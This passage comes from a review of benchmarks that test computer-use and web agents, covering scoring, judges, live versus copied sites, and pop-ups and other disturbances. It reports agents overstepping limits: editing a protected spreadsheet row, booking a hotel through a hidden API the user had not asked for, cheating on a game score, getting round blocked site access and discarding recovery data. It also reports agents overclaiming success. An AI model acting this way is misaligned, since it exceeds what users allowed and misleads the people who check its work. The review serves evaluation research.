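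GPT-5.5 can evidently still do most of what it does on this test when it has no terminal. Its heavy use of code therefore looks more like a preference than a workaround for poor interface skills, at least on ordinary web applications. The evidence is limited, because each figure comes from a single run per task and GPT-5.5 also received extra advice when it had the command line.

A command line can also make a weak model perform worse. Qwen 3.5 9B's partial score fell from 20.2% to 7.0% with a command line, because the model kept mixing up the formats of its two tools and issuing invalid commands.

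### The purchase-order task

In Task 035 of *OSWorld 2.0*, an accountant asks the agent to complete the month's purchase-order form, a workbook that already contains each team's requests. The manager has posted rules on budgets and suppliers in a team chat, and more messages arrive while the agent works. One makes an exception for a camera the marketing team wants. A later one raises the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to apply the latest rules and add the approved purchases to the form.

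A modern workbook file is a compressed bundle of files, mostly XML text. GPT-5.5 bypassed the spreadsheet program and edited this text directly. It overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases as new rows. Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the visible interface and kept the workbook intact, but missed a late approval relating to Salesforce from a colleague called Emily.

Only GPT-5.5's mistake, changing the protected row, has much to do with writing code. If the spreadsheet program enforced the protection, it would have refused the change, but an agent that edits the file directly can make it anyway. An agent could overlook the approval whether it clicked through the interface or wrote code. MiniMax M3 made both mistakes.

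Task 058 shows another way code can produce the wrong kind of result. The agent has to follow a video tutorial and build a slide animation with the Morph effect. GPT-5.5 identified the technique but delivered a series of finished images instead of objects the user could edit in the presentation program. Opus 4.7 worked in the program itself and also failed, producing approximate picture objects. In Task 100, by contrast, an agent can succeed either by using the interface or by editing the program's stored data directly.

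### When the judge can't read the terminal

Code also makes some tests harder to score. On MyPCBench, a language model judges each run against a checklist, using the agent's list of actions and its screenshots. The output of terminal commands often doesn't appear in the screenshots, and these commands made up 52% of GPT-5.5's actions in Jang and colleagues' trials.

GPT-5.5's later official score is 45.1%, or 83 of the 184 tasks, according to a copy of the leaderboard published by Yutori (2026). Hu and colleagues obtained 85.0% with a judge that also read terminal output and the agent's tool responses. They conclude that scoring from screenshots underestimates agents that tend to use the command line.

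The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 85.0% counts a task as solved if any of three runs succeeds. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 45.1% success rate would solve 83.5% of tasks within three attempts (1 − 0.549³), which would explain almost all of the difference. Extra attempts probably explain less than that, since an agent tends to fail the same hard tasks repeatedly. Hu and colleagues also used a different judge model and allowed 150 steps instead of 100.

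Another model's results suggest that the terminal output mattered. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which used the terminal for less than 1% of its actions, scored 9.2% under Hu and colleagues' rules, compared with an official score of 7.6%, so the extra attempts and steps evidently helped it little. They may have helped GPT-5.5 much more, though, because a stronger model has more tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Judging the same GPT-5.5 runs with and without the terminal output would show how much the judge missed without it.

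A judge that looks for visible work is sometimes right to reject a run. In one case, a Claude model used commands to fetch data from a project-management application but never opened the three projects the checklist required. The checklist was too strict if the user only wanted information from those projects, but reading the data would not be enough if the user wanted the agent to move a card or save a file.

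GPT-5.5 tended to find an answer in the terminal and stop without carrying out the request. Jang and colleagues therefore told it to use the terminal for looking things up and the interface for doing what the user had asked. In a preliminary run without this instruction, access to a terminal lowered GPT-5.5's partial score by about 24 points.

### Whether scripting counts as avoidance

Steelman Labs says that agents bypassed the intended method on most *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, and it blames agents' poor results mainly on such avoidance. It argues that going around an interface can have side effects, because the software's designers never intended people to use it that way, and that working out a website's internal code takes more effort than clicking a button.

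Skilled people also write scripts instead of clicking through an interface. An accountant with thousands of blank cells to fill would use a formula or a macro, and this wouldn't suggest that they can't use a spreadsheet. Epoch AI treats the terminal as part of using a computer, and Hu and colleagues describe real computer work as combining the interface for visual checks with the command line for precise or repetitive operations.

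This reply works well for the spreadsheet task, because the user gets the file they asked for, but less well for a hotel task that Steelman Labs describes. The user had asked the agent only to select a suite and planned to enter the personal details themselves, but GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the internal address that handles bookings and submitted the reservation there. In another task, which involves a browser game, Opus 4.7 tried to set its recorded score to 150 without earning it, which would be cheating even if a skilled person did it.

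Steelman Labs' claim about "most" tasks fits GPT-5.5, which worked mainly through code, APIs or files in 71% of its runs, but not Opus 4.7, which did so in 14%. A narrower count in *OSWorld 2.0*, limited to bypasses the paper classifies as unsafe, lists 27 tasks for GPT-5.5 and 45 for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 has the higher count mainly because it often changed system-level settings. Hidden APIs, the kind of shortcut in the hotel example, account for only six of GPT-5.5's tasks and three of Opus 4.7's.

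The available figures don't support the claim that writing code wastes effort either. GPT-5.5, which prefers code, produced about 37,000 tokens per workflow, while Opus 4.7 produced about 150,000 for nearly the same partial score, though GPT-5.5 may simply be a more concise model.

The charge is strongest for software that an agent can't reach with code. The clearest example is a program on a remote desktop, which runs on another computer and sends the agent only a picture. Commands in the agent's own terminal can't access the program or its files. An agent also has little choice but to click when an employer has disabled the command line and the software has no API.

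Few programs in *OSWorld 2.0* are so closed. The design program FreeCAD has its own Python console, and agents used scripts to edit images and video. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score in the browser game with a script that read the picture and pressed the keys. But in an interactive puzzle, it resorted to dragging pieces with the mouse and failed because it could not reliably locate and place them. GPT-5.5's 23.9% on MyPCBench with only a mouse and keyboard is therefore a better guide than its command-line scores for a company that wants an agent to work on a remote desktop.

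## Browser agents on live websites

An agent usually can't edit the underlying files or database of another company's website, so it has to work through the pages the site serves. Researchers test this skill on real sites or on copies that run on their own machines.

### Copied sites and live sites

Testers reset a copied site before each attempt, much as they do an OSWorld virtual machine. They restore the same database, so every agent sees the same products, prices and layout, and a program can check afterwards whether an order exists. *WebArena* (2023) built its copies from open-source software and filled them with data from real sites. In one task, the agent finds Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plans a route between them on a map and adds it to a file in a code repository. Copies also avoid bot checks and unpredictable changes in content, which make it hard to compare agents tested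 at different times.

A live site can change between two attempts at the same task. An item named in the instruction may have sold out, or a redesign may have moved a filter into a menu. A cookie consent banner may cover the page until the agent responds to it, and some pages require a login. Many sites also try to detect automated visitors, and may show them a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs) or block the page from loading. *TimeWarp* (2026) predicts that these defences will become stricter. It also notes that studying redesigns on live sites is impractical, because meaningful changes usually take a long time to appear.

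### WebArena and its repaired version

In WebArena's first trials, an agent based on GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%, according to Steel.dev's *WebArena*. By January 2025, OpenAI's Operator had reached 58.1%, and faults in the test were becoming a serious limit on scores. *WebChoreArena* (2025) examined 229 tasks that three leading models had all failed, and found wrong or ambiguous annotations in 75 of them and faulty grading in another 59. These faulty tasks made up about a fifth of the tasks it considered, so even an excellent agent would have scored only around 80%.

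Some of the faults were simple. *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected 71 tasks, including one whose answer key gave 24 orders instead of 21. Grading free-text answers was harder. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a question that asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. One agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, so a grader has to add the two to find that the total, 53 minutes, is wrong.

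WebArena-Verified, the repaired version of WebArena, has audited tasks and answers and uses fixed rules for grading, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). Parts of a copied website can still become unavailable, however. *Web$hell* (2026) ran only 789 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 would not download.

GPT-5.4 completed 67.3% of WebArena-Verified in March 2026, compared with 65.4% for GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. The 78% human score comes from the original WebArena, before it was repaired, so it is unclear how far agents still trail people. OpenAI didn't include a WebArena score in its September announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

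### The fall from 90%

WebVoyager, the most widely used early test on live sites, has 643 tasks on 15 websites. Its original agent completed 59.1% of them with screenshots and 44.3% with text alone, according to *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026). By early 2025, both OpenAI and the company Browser Use were reporting success rates close to 90%.

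Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) argued in *An Illusion of Progress?* that these scores were inflated. They built a simple agent that only searched Google and looked for the answer on a page from the results. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, so about half of them required hardly any use of the target website.

The team then built a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. They first checked 650 tasks from the older Mind2Web and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. The new test combines 225 selected or rewritten tasks with 75 new ones and leaves out ambiguous tasks and sites with strong bot protection. Tasks count as easy if a person needs at most five steps and hard if they need at least 11. The naive search agent solved 22% of a sample.

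Six agents attempted all 300 tasks. They started each task on the relevant website and were told not to use Google. At least two people judged every run, with a third to settle disagreements. Xue and colleagues also developed an automatic judge, WebJudge. It lists the task's requirements, picks out the most relevant screenshots, and judges the run from these and the agent's actions. It ignores the agent's final message because agents often made false claims.

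| Agent | Success judged by people | Success judged by WebJudge (o4-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.3% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% |

Operator scored 26 points below its WebVoyager result, and Browser Use fell by about 60 points. Only Operator and Claude 3.7 clearly beat SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. But the comparison was uneven, because SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E all ran on the same GPT-4o model with at most 25 steps, while Claude 3.7 had 50 and Operator often took more than 100 screenshots. The three GPT-4o agents scored within three points of one another, which suggests that the model and the number of steps mattered more than the design of the harness.

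The two leading agents, Claude 3.7 and Operator, already did well on easy tasks, completing 90.4% and 83.1% of them. Across all six agents, success fell by about 32 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15 from medium to hard. Filtering and sorting accounted for 57.7% of Operator's errors. These steps were graded strictly, so an agent asked for items under $50 failed if it set the filter to $25. That is fair when the shopper wants to see every option but harsh when any cheap item would do.

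WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge using the same model. It still scored Claude 3.7 nine points too low, so it is better suited to rough comparisons than to ranking agents with similar scores.

### Scores above 90% in 2026

About a year later, developers reported scores above 90% on the same test. OpenAI announced 92.8% for GPT-5.4 working from screenshots alone. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* lists 90.5% for an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 and 97.0% for Browser Use's cloud agent.

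Browser Use graded its agent with an AI judge that it had built and aligned with human judges. The company also used this judge in the automated process that improved the agent, so the agent may have overfit to the judge. Browser Use says it guarded against this by keeping training and validation tasks separate.

An agent's score can depend heavily on the judge. Steel.dev reports that Yutori's Navigator scored 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with WebJudge, an automatic judge. A Claude 4.5 model scored lower with human judges (55.0%) than with WebJudge (59.3%), so automatic scores can't be converted into human ones by adding a fixed number of points.

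*HyWe* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 74.7%, 18 points below OpenAI's figure for the older GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified, so the gap probably comes from the harness or the judge. The same factors probably explain the differences in GPT-5's scores. *HyWe* lists it at 57.7%, but in Princeton's independent tests, published as *Online Mind2Web*, it scored 42.3% in one harness and 32.0% in another. Princeton has paused updates to this leaderboard, so it can't be used to check the scores above 90%.

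Scores of about 90% are still plausible. Steel.dev reports that the developer of the agent using Claude Opus 4.6 published the results of all 300 tasks, so outsiders can check them. Agents have probably improved since Operator scored 61.3%, but nobody can measure precisely by how much while each developer uses a different judge.

High scores on popular sites may not carry over to less familiar ones. The *WebRetriever* (2026) benchmark covers 800 websites in many industries and languages, and one task involves the advanced search form of a Japanese library catalogue. On one part of the benchmark, *WebFovea* (2026) reports human-verified scores of 28% for an agent using Kimi K3 and 11% for Browser Use with GPT-4o. The same Browser Use agent had scored 30% on Online-Mind2Web. The WebRetriever tasks may be harder, so the drop doesn't show how much unfamiliar sites contributed.

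### Longer tasks on live sites

In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 much longer tasks. They asked 248 people in the United States and Britain to describe tasks from their own Chrome histories, and kept 696 of the 2,380 descriptions. They used GPT-5.4 to combine related descriptions into 90 longer tasks and expand others into 80 hard ones, which people then reviewed. The researchers wrote the remaining 30 themselves.

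In one easy task, the agent must find a recipe for Brussels sprouts, check whether a cooking pot comes in light green and play a video about installing a dishwasher. In a hard one, it must plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each. The agents worked in OSWorld's virtual machine, mainly in Chrome, and could take up to 100 steps. The table gives the share of tasks in which they met every requirement.

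| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1% | 17.4% | 4.6% | 13.5% |

A language model judged each requirement separately, with about six per task. On 120 runs that people also judged, this method's overall verdict matched theirs 92.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the Online-Mind2Web judge. This suggests that a judge that works well on short tasks can be much less reliable on long ones.

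Doubling the step limit from 100 to 200 raised Opus 4.6's completion rate from 44.5% to 76.5%. Much of its apparent weakness on long tasks therefore came from running out of steps, which fits the view that models have ability they don't get to use. The extra steps didn't help Qwen3.5-9B, which had finished one of 76 hard tasks by step 100 and no more by step 200. Hu and colleagues did improve a small model by training it to recover from errors, which raised its success rate within three attempts from 24.1% to 34.9%.

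Even with 200 steps, Opus 4.6 sometimes gathered information without writing the document the user asked for. Long runs are also slow and expensive. Opus 4.6 took about 30 minutes to run 100 steps, at a cost of $2.50.

### When a site refuses the agent

If a bot check stops an agent from booking a table, the user doesn't get the table, but the failure is little evidence of whether the agent can use a booking form. Stopping at the check may even be the right thing to do. Whether to count such a run as a failure depends on whether the test is meant to measure usefulness or skill, and studies treat these runs differently.

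Xue and colleagues excluded heavily protected sites before testing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) dropped 12 candidate tasks whose sites blocked automated access or did not load. Jang and colleagues removed tasks that required a login, but told their judge to count a requirement as failed if a block prevented the agent from meeting it. Browser Use kept all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks and attributed its few failures to unavailable sites, ambiguous instructions and websites that had changed.

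*Back to Basics* (2026) used a more precise rule, excluding an Online-Mind2Web site if at least half of the attempts there ended with the agent reporting a bot check or a refusal of access. The rule excluded nine sites with a total of 20 tasks. The agents never tried to get past a check. The rule depends on the agent's own explanation, so an agent that wrongly blamed a bot check could make a usable site look blocked.

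Leaving out those 20 tasks raised the agent's score only slightly, from 25.7% to 26.1%. On WebVoyager, *Back to Basics* removed 107 impossible or outdated tasks, and the score rose from 60.3% to 69.2%. *RMSWeb* (2026) kept 588 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks and notes that the team behind Microsoft's Fara models kept 595, so two WebVoyager scores may not be based on the same tasks.

Bot checks matter more for the best agents, which fail few tasks for other reasons. An agent that failed all 20 of those Online-Mind2Web tasks could score at most 93.3%, below Browser Use's 97.0%. Sites may block visitors from some networks more often than others, so two equally skilled agents could get different scores.

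When a website denied it access, Opus 4.6 sometimes opened an archived copy in the Wayback Machine, and it recovered a class schedule this way. Jang and colleagues list this among the agent's surprising capabilities but warn that such workarounds can bypass access restrictions. An archived schedule may also be out of date.

### Whether scores on copied sites carry over

An agent's score on copied sites poorly predicts its score on live ones. GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, which uses copied sites, and 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live ones, so live sites are not always harder for agents. Operator did about as well on WebArena as on Online-Mind2Web, but far better on WebVoyager. These benchmarks use different tasks and graders. WebArena's original grading rules could also be too strict. In one set of runs cited by Xue and colleagues, the rules counted 30.8% of Claude 3.7's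 attempts as successful, while people judged 55.1% successful.

*Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), from Microsoft, offers a closer comparison because it rebuilt WebVoyager's websites as copies that can be reset. Five small models scored between 12.8 and 33.1 points lower on the copies than their developers had reported on the live sites. Microsoft's team reviewed the runs with both grading methods and attributes the drop to grading. The judge for live runs was instructed to accept the agent's written answer even without evidence. The new checker also examines the pages the agent visited and the site's database, which revealed agents that had skipped filters or reported bookings they never submitted.

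The models' ranking changed less than their scores. The same models came first and last on both versions, although the others changed places. The best and worst models were about 7 points apart on the live websites and about 28 points apart on the copies, so stricter grading also made the differences between models easier to see.

Copies of websites can also mislead because they leave things out. For *WebAnything* (2026), three people compared 14 pages from WebHarbor, a collection of copied sites, with the originals. They found severe differences on six pages and minor ones on the other eight. *WebAnything* presents a rival system, but *WebHarbor* (2026) itself warns that a strong score on its copies doesn't guarantee the same performance or safe behaviour on live sites.

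Copied sites are therefore better for comparing agents and checking that an action happened, but only a live trial can show whether an agent copes with blocked access, changing stock and redesigns. How much copying a site changes an agent's score is still unknown, because even Microsoft's comparison relied on live results from other teams. To find out, researchers would need to run the same agent on the same tasks, with the same grader, on a copy and on the live site.

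## Pop-ups, moving elements and other disturbances

A disturbance is a change the agent did not cause, such as a pop-up, a moved button or a lost connection. Live websites change on their own, so it is hard to tell how much any one disturbance harms an agent. Researchers get a clearer answer by running the same task with and without an added disturbance.

### Everyday disturbances and deliberate attacks

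Most of the disturbances in these tests fall into five groups. None of them changes the task itself, as a new message from the user's manager might.

| Disturbance | Example | What a careful person does |
|---|---|---|
| Something covers the screen | A chat notification hides the Save button | Reads it, closes it if it doesn't matter, and carries on |
| The layout changes | A banner loads and pushes a form down the page | Finds the button again before clicking |
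| A window closes or shrinks | A program crashes halfway through a task | Reopens it and checks what was lost |
| Access fails | The network drops, or a login prompt appears | Retries once or twice, then tells the user or asks for the password |
| The screen changes between look and click | A pop-up drifts across the page | Watches it while moving the mouse |

An attacker can also create a pop-up with text meant to trick the agent into clicking something harmful. Resisting these attacks and coping with ordinary interruptions are different skills. An agent that closed every dialog unread would avoid many traps, but it would also dismiss a warning about unsaved work.

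Research on both distraction and deception dates to at least 2024. Ma and colleagues' *Caution for the Environment* used questions about fixed screens to test whether irrelevant content distracted models, while Yanzhe Zhang and colleagues studied pop-ups designed to deceive agents. The two problems can overlap, as in *RealGUINoise*, where Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count fake search bars and misleading video thumbnails as everyday disturbances because people meet them in normal use.

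### Nine disturbances added to OSWorld

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine ordinary disturbances to each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, making 3,321 disturbed tasks. In the table, "marks" are shapes drawn over the desktop, like those of a screensaver. An "accidental touch" is a menu or button click that the agent did not choose. The last column shows the team's own remedy, built on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small specialist model.

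| Condition | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 22.4% | 24.2% | 27.8% |
| Pop-ups | 15.5% | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Changed resolution | 14.3% | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| Marks | 20.4% | 23.3% | 27.3% |
| Subtitles | 19.3% | 22.8% | 26.5% |
| Overlapping windows | 18.9% | 19.3% | 21.2% |
| Accidental touch | 14.4% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| Minimised window | 15.2% | 20.8% | 24.5% |
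| Network error | 19.8% | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| Verification prompt | 9.4% | 10.5% | 20.2% |

Across the nine disturbances, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate averaged 18.1%, a quarter below its undisturbed rate. Pop-ups, changed resolution and verification prompts each cut the rate by more than half, while marks and subtitles barely affected it. The network error also had little effect, probably because many OSWorld tasks take place in desktop programs that don't need a connection.

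In the recorded runs, the agent sometimes clicked on a pop-up that wasn't covering anything it needed. After an accidental touch opened a menu, it focused on the menu instead of the file it had been creating. When a window disappeared, the agent assumed that its last action had closed the window. It also kept trying when there was no network.

The absolute scores are very low by current standards. All nine models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and five of the six generalist models scored below 9% even without a disturbance. The models also had at most 10 or 15 steps (the paper gives both figures). Closing a pop-up and returning to the task could take two of ten steps, so the step limit, rather than confusion, may explain some of the failures.

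As a remedy, Sun and colleagues first trained the model with a version of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. In their version, the attempts take place under different disturbances, so training favours actions that work despite them. They then added an "onlooker", a second model that describes what changed on the screen after each action. Before work begins, the onlooker also checks the computer against a list of known faults and requests a fresh start if it finds one.

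This raised the average score under disturbance by 4.2 points, but it also raised the undisturbed score by 3.6, so much of the benefit may be general improvement on the tasks. The largest gains came on pop-ups and verification prompts. On the other seven disturbances, the average gain was 2.4 points, less than on the undisturbed tasks.

The remedy might work less well in practice than in the experiment, for two reasons. The training used 128 tasks from AgentHijack, so the agent had practised on part of the test. A fresh start can also remove a verification prompt altogether, whereas an employee usually has to enter a password to get past one.

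### Dialogs that need more than a click on "Close"

Phone agents face the same kinds of interruption. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *D-GARA*, gave agents 152 tasks in eight Android apps, including ones for shopping, maps and social media. When particular words appear on the screen, their software shows a low-battery warning, permission request, update prompt or similar interruption. The last column of the table covers only tasks that the agent solved without an interruption, and gives the share that it also solved with one.

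| Model | Undisturbed | Interrupted | Solved tasks that it solved again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 53.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 39.6% |

The last column overstates the harm from interruptions. Gemini solved 122 tasks without interruptions and 104 with them, but only 90 were the same tasks, so it lost 32 and gained 14. A low-battery warning is very unlikely to have helped with those 14, so ordinary variation between runs probably explains them and some of the 32 losses. The net loss of 18 tasks is a better estimate of the harm.

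Many dialogs were easy to dismiss, for example with a "Close" button beside "Install now". Chen and colleagues also tested agents without that option, so an agent had to install the update, for example, and then find its way back to the task. Two small models did much worse under this condition. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 96% of its successes when it could close the dialog and 41% when it couldn't. AgentCPM-GUI-8B fell from 82% to 9%.

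An interruption can also cause errors after the agent has handled it. In one run, an app crashed after GPT-4o typed a search term. GPT-4o recognised the crash, reopened the app and returned to the search page, but then pressed the search button without retyping the term. Its record of earlier actions included entering the term, but the box on the screen now contained the app's own suggestions.

Agents sometimes force their way past an obstacle instead of pausing or asking. For example, during an *OSWorld 2.0* task, GPT-5.5 repeatedly killed LibreOffice and then discarded the document-recovery data.

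### A website that suddenly needs a double click

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 149 tasks across ten purpose-built websites. Each model attempted every task on the normal site and under six disturbances, with up to 100 steps. The agents received the page's code as well as screenshots. The scores are shares of checkpoints met, not of tasks finished.

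| Condition | Checkpoints met, average of eight models | Average steps by agents | Average steps by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 53.9% | 62 | 7.0 |
| Redundant and misleading page code | 49.9% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Shifted, rotated or resized elements | 45.8% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Actions that fail at random | 46.2% | 67 | 10.3 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 73 | 9.7 |
| Double click needed, with a notice | 31.3% | 87 | 7.8 |
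| Double click needed, without a notice | 26.2% | 91 | 7.7 |

The human testers, all computer science graduate students, met every checkpoint in every condition. Their results show that the disturbances can be handled with few extra steps. When 35% of actions failed at random, the students took 10.3 steps, close to the 10.8 (7 ÷ 0.65) that a person would need instead of 7 if they simply repeated each failed action.

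Agents' performance fell most when opening an item required a double click. A single click only selected the item, and the agent had to work out that it needed to click twice. Even when a notice on the page explained the rule, agents met only 31% of the checkpoints. Slowness can't explain this, because the site waited for the agent. We would expect such a large drop from a small change in a familiar action if the agents' competence were shallow.

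The human comparison is less fair than it looks. Bai and colleagues call the students' result an "oracle", an upper limit, and seven steps per task suggests that the students knew the sites well, so their result doesn't show how newcomers would do. Few real websites require a double click, so the 11-point loss to pop-ups probably matters more in daily use than the 28-point loss to the silent rule change.

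Disturbances also made the agents' reports less reliable. The agents overstated their success even on the normal sites, and when the click rules were changed, they claimed up to 5.3 successes for each real one.

### Clicking where the pop-up used to be

Task 052 of *OSWorld 2.0* is the hotel task in which GPT-5.5 bypassed the website's buttons. A promotional pop-up, "Save $88 and travel tonight", appears over the search results and keeps moving around the screen. The agent has to get past it to reach the hotel.

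The harness takes a screenshot in which the pop-up is at the upper right. The model finds the Close button and returns its coordinates, which are correct for that image. By the time the harness clicks there, the pop-up has moved. In the next screenshot it is at the lower left, and the model returns new coordinates that will also be out of date when the harness clicks.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent observed but is invalid on the screen where it lands. The definition excludes clicks that were wrong from the start, so it separates timing errors from grounding errors.

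Suppose a pop-up moves in a straight line at 40 pixels per second, its Close button is 24 pixels wide, and the agent takes 5 seconds from screenshot to click. The pop-up moves 200 pixels before the agent clicks. A click aimed at the centre of the button hits only if the button has moved less than 12 pixels, so the agent would have to act within 0.3 seconds. With a 5-second delay, it could hit the button only if the pop-up moved slower than 2.4 pixels per second. Each extra second of thinking adds 40 pixels to the error.

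The agent could instead compare two screenshots, estimate the pop-up's speed and aim 200 pixels ahead of it. But if the click took 6 seconds rather than 5, it would miss by 40 pixels. The agent would have to predict its delay to within 0.3 seconds, and the pop-up would have to keep the same speed and direction.

Element references would probably avoid this problem on a web page, but not where the agent sees the pop-up only as part of an image.

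*OSWorld 2.0* describes some tasks with moving screens as structurally impossible for agents that work from separate screenshots. Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up in Task 052 and continued to the checkout, so that task is not impossible. On the test's six tasks of this type, GPT-5.5 earned an average partial score of 57.8% and Opus 4.7 earned 36.1%. However, GPT-5.5 used its script for the browser game, so its score partly reflects ways around the timing problem.

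### Telling slowness from misunderstanding

An agent may miss a moving button because it is too slow or because it doesn't understand the screen. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, separated these causes with five simple tasks, such as clicking a moving balloon or a notification that soon disappears. They included only agents that could do the task with the screen paused.

They then ran each task in three ways. In the first, the screen stayed still while the agent reasoned. In the second, the agent saw a changing screen, but an action that suited the original screen still counted. In the third, the action had to suit the screen at the moment it arrived. An agent that fails only in the third condition has understood the task and coped with the changing images, but its action no longer suits the screen by the time it arrives.

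Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, clicked the disappearing notification in every trial of the first two conditions and in none of the third, because it took 5.3 seconds to respond and the notification lasted 4. Its success rate on a balloon moving at 8 pixels per second also fell from 100% to 0%. It answered before the deadline in that test, but the balloon had moved by the time the click arrived. A single measure of response time would not distinguish these two failures.

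Asking the model to start again with a new screenshot can make it miss a moving target. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the model's original click always hit it. When a change in the balloon's position triggered a second round of reasoning, the extra delay made every click miss. It worked better to keep the decision to click the balloon and update only the coordinates from the newest screenshot just before clicking. This took about a millisecond and raised success from 0% to 100% at speeds of 4 to 16 pixels per second.

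The model had not changed, so the result is strong evidence that it already had an ability it could not use. The harness made a similar difference when agents had 8 seconds to respond. The same model always succeeded in Chen and Wang's own harness and never did in the Agent S3 framework.

The method is limited because the researchers designed each update for a particular task, specifying in advance which object the software should follow. Updating the position also can't help when the right action changes, as in a task where a trading signal reversed while the model was thinking. The largest model in the study had 31 billion parameters, and leading models may be slower or faster.

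### Whether stronger models lose less

In D-GARA, interruptions hurt larger generalist models less than small or specialist ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o retained the largest shares of their uninterrupted success rates, and both handled every permission request. Chen and colleagues suggest that better planning helped, because most interruptions require the agent to decide what to do next.

Other results don't follow this pattern. In StressWeb, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest undisturbed score, 43.0%, but lost only 4.5 points to pop-ups, while GPT-5.2 started at 55.5% and lost 15.7 points. Claude Opus 4.5, however, made better use of the double-click notice than Sonnet 4.5, meeting 39.0% of the checkpoints against 31.6%, even though Sonnet had scored slightly higher on the normal sites. A stronger model may therefore adapt better to a new rule without handling pop-ups better.

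The most recent broad test shows that how well agents handle disturbances depends heavily on the software around the model. Wu and colleagues added 42 kinds of disturbance to 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Six of their seven agents used GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Anthropic's computer-use agent, used Claude Opus 4.8. The web agents lost between 14% and 43% of their undisturbed success rate.

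Without disturbances, two phone agents using the same GPT-5.5 model each solved 14 of the 35 tasks. One solved nine and the other three when disturbances were added. That difference can't be due to the model, although with so few tasks some of it may be due to chance.

Timing disturbances, such as delays and interruptions, reduced these agents' success rate the most, by 35% on average. Changes to appearance reduced it by 16%. Ambiguous or misleading content and controls that responded in unusual ways fell in between. The timing figure includes incoming calls and phone notifications, which reduced the agents' success rate to zero.

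Agents also took more risks in disturbed runs. The Claude agent avoided the unsafe actions on the researchers' list in 98.6% of undisturbed runs but only 78.6% of disturbed ones. This suggests that a strong model's safe behavior in undisturbed runs poorly predicts how it will behave when something unexpected appears.

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, and the only model from the second half of 2026 that they are known to have tested is Qwen3.8-27B. The newest leading models may well cope better with dialogs and changed rules. They may also be quicker, since Astra takes about half as long as GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0. But even if the 5-second delay in the pop-up example were halved, the click would still land 100 pixels from the button.

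## Long workflows: most steps done, few tasks finished

Unlike the disturbances in those experiments, events during long office work can change the agent's task. For instance, a colleague's email may correct a figure that the agent has already entered. Some of the 108 workflows that the OSWorld team built for *OSWorld 2.0* include such changes.

### An expense claim from start to finish

In Task 008, the user asks the agent to submit a claim in ExpenseFlow, an imitation of a corporate expenses system. The agent has to find the account codes and upload rules in a guideline document that is already open. The receipts and e-tickets are in the user's email, and the matching charges are in an online bank account. A receipt for an Airbnb stay shows several dollar amounts, and the agent has to work out which one to claim. It also needs a personal ID that appears only in an earlier expense report.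 While the agent works, a new email changes one of the figures, so it has to revisit earlier decisions. If the evidence is still incomplete or inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

The email service, the bank and the expenses system are among 31 websites that the team built and hosts itself, which lets the test software deliver emails or chat messages while the agent is working. The team gave most of the sites invented names, partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't end up on the real Gmail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers the agent's questions using only facts that the task's author supplied. Agents in the original OSWorld were told not to ask questions.

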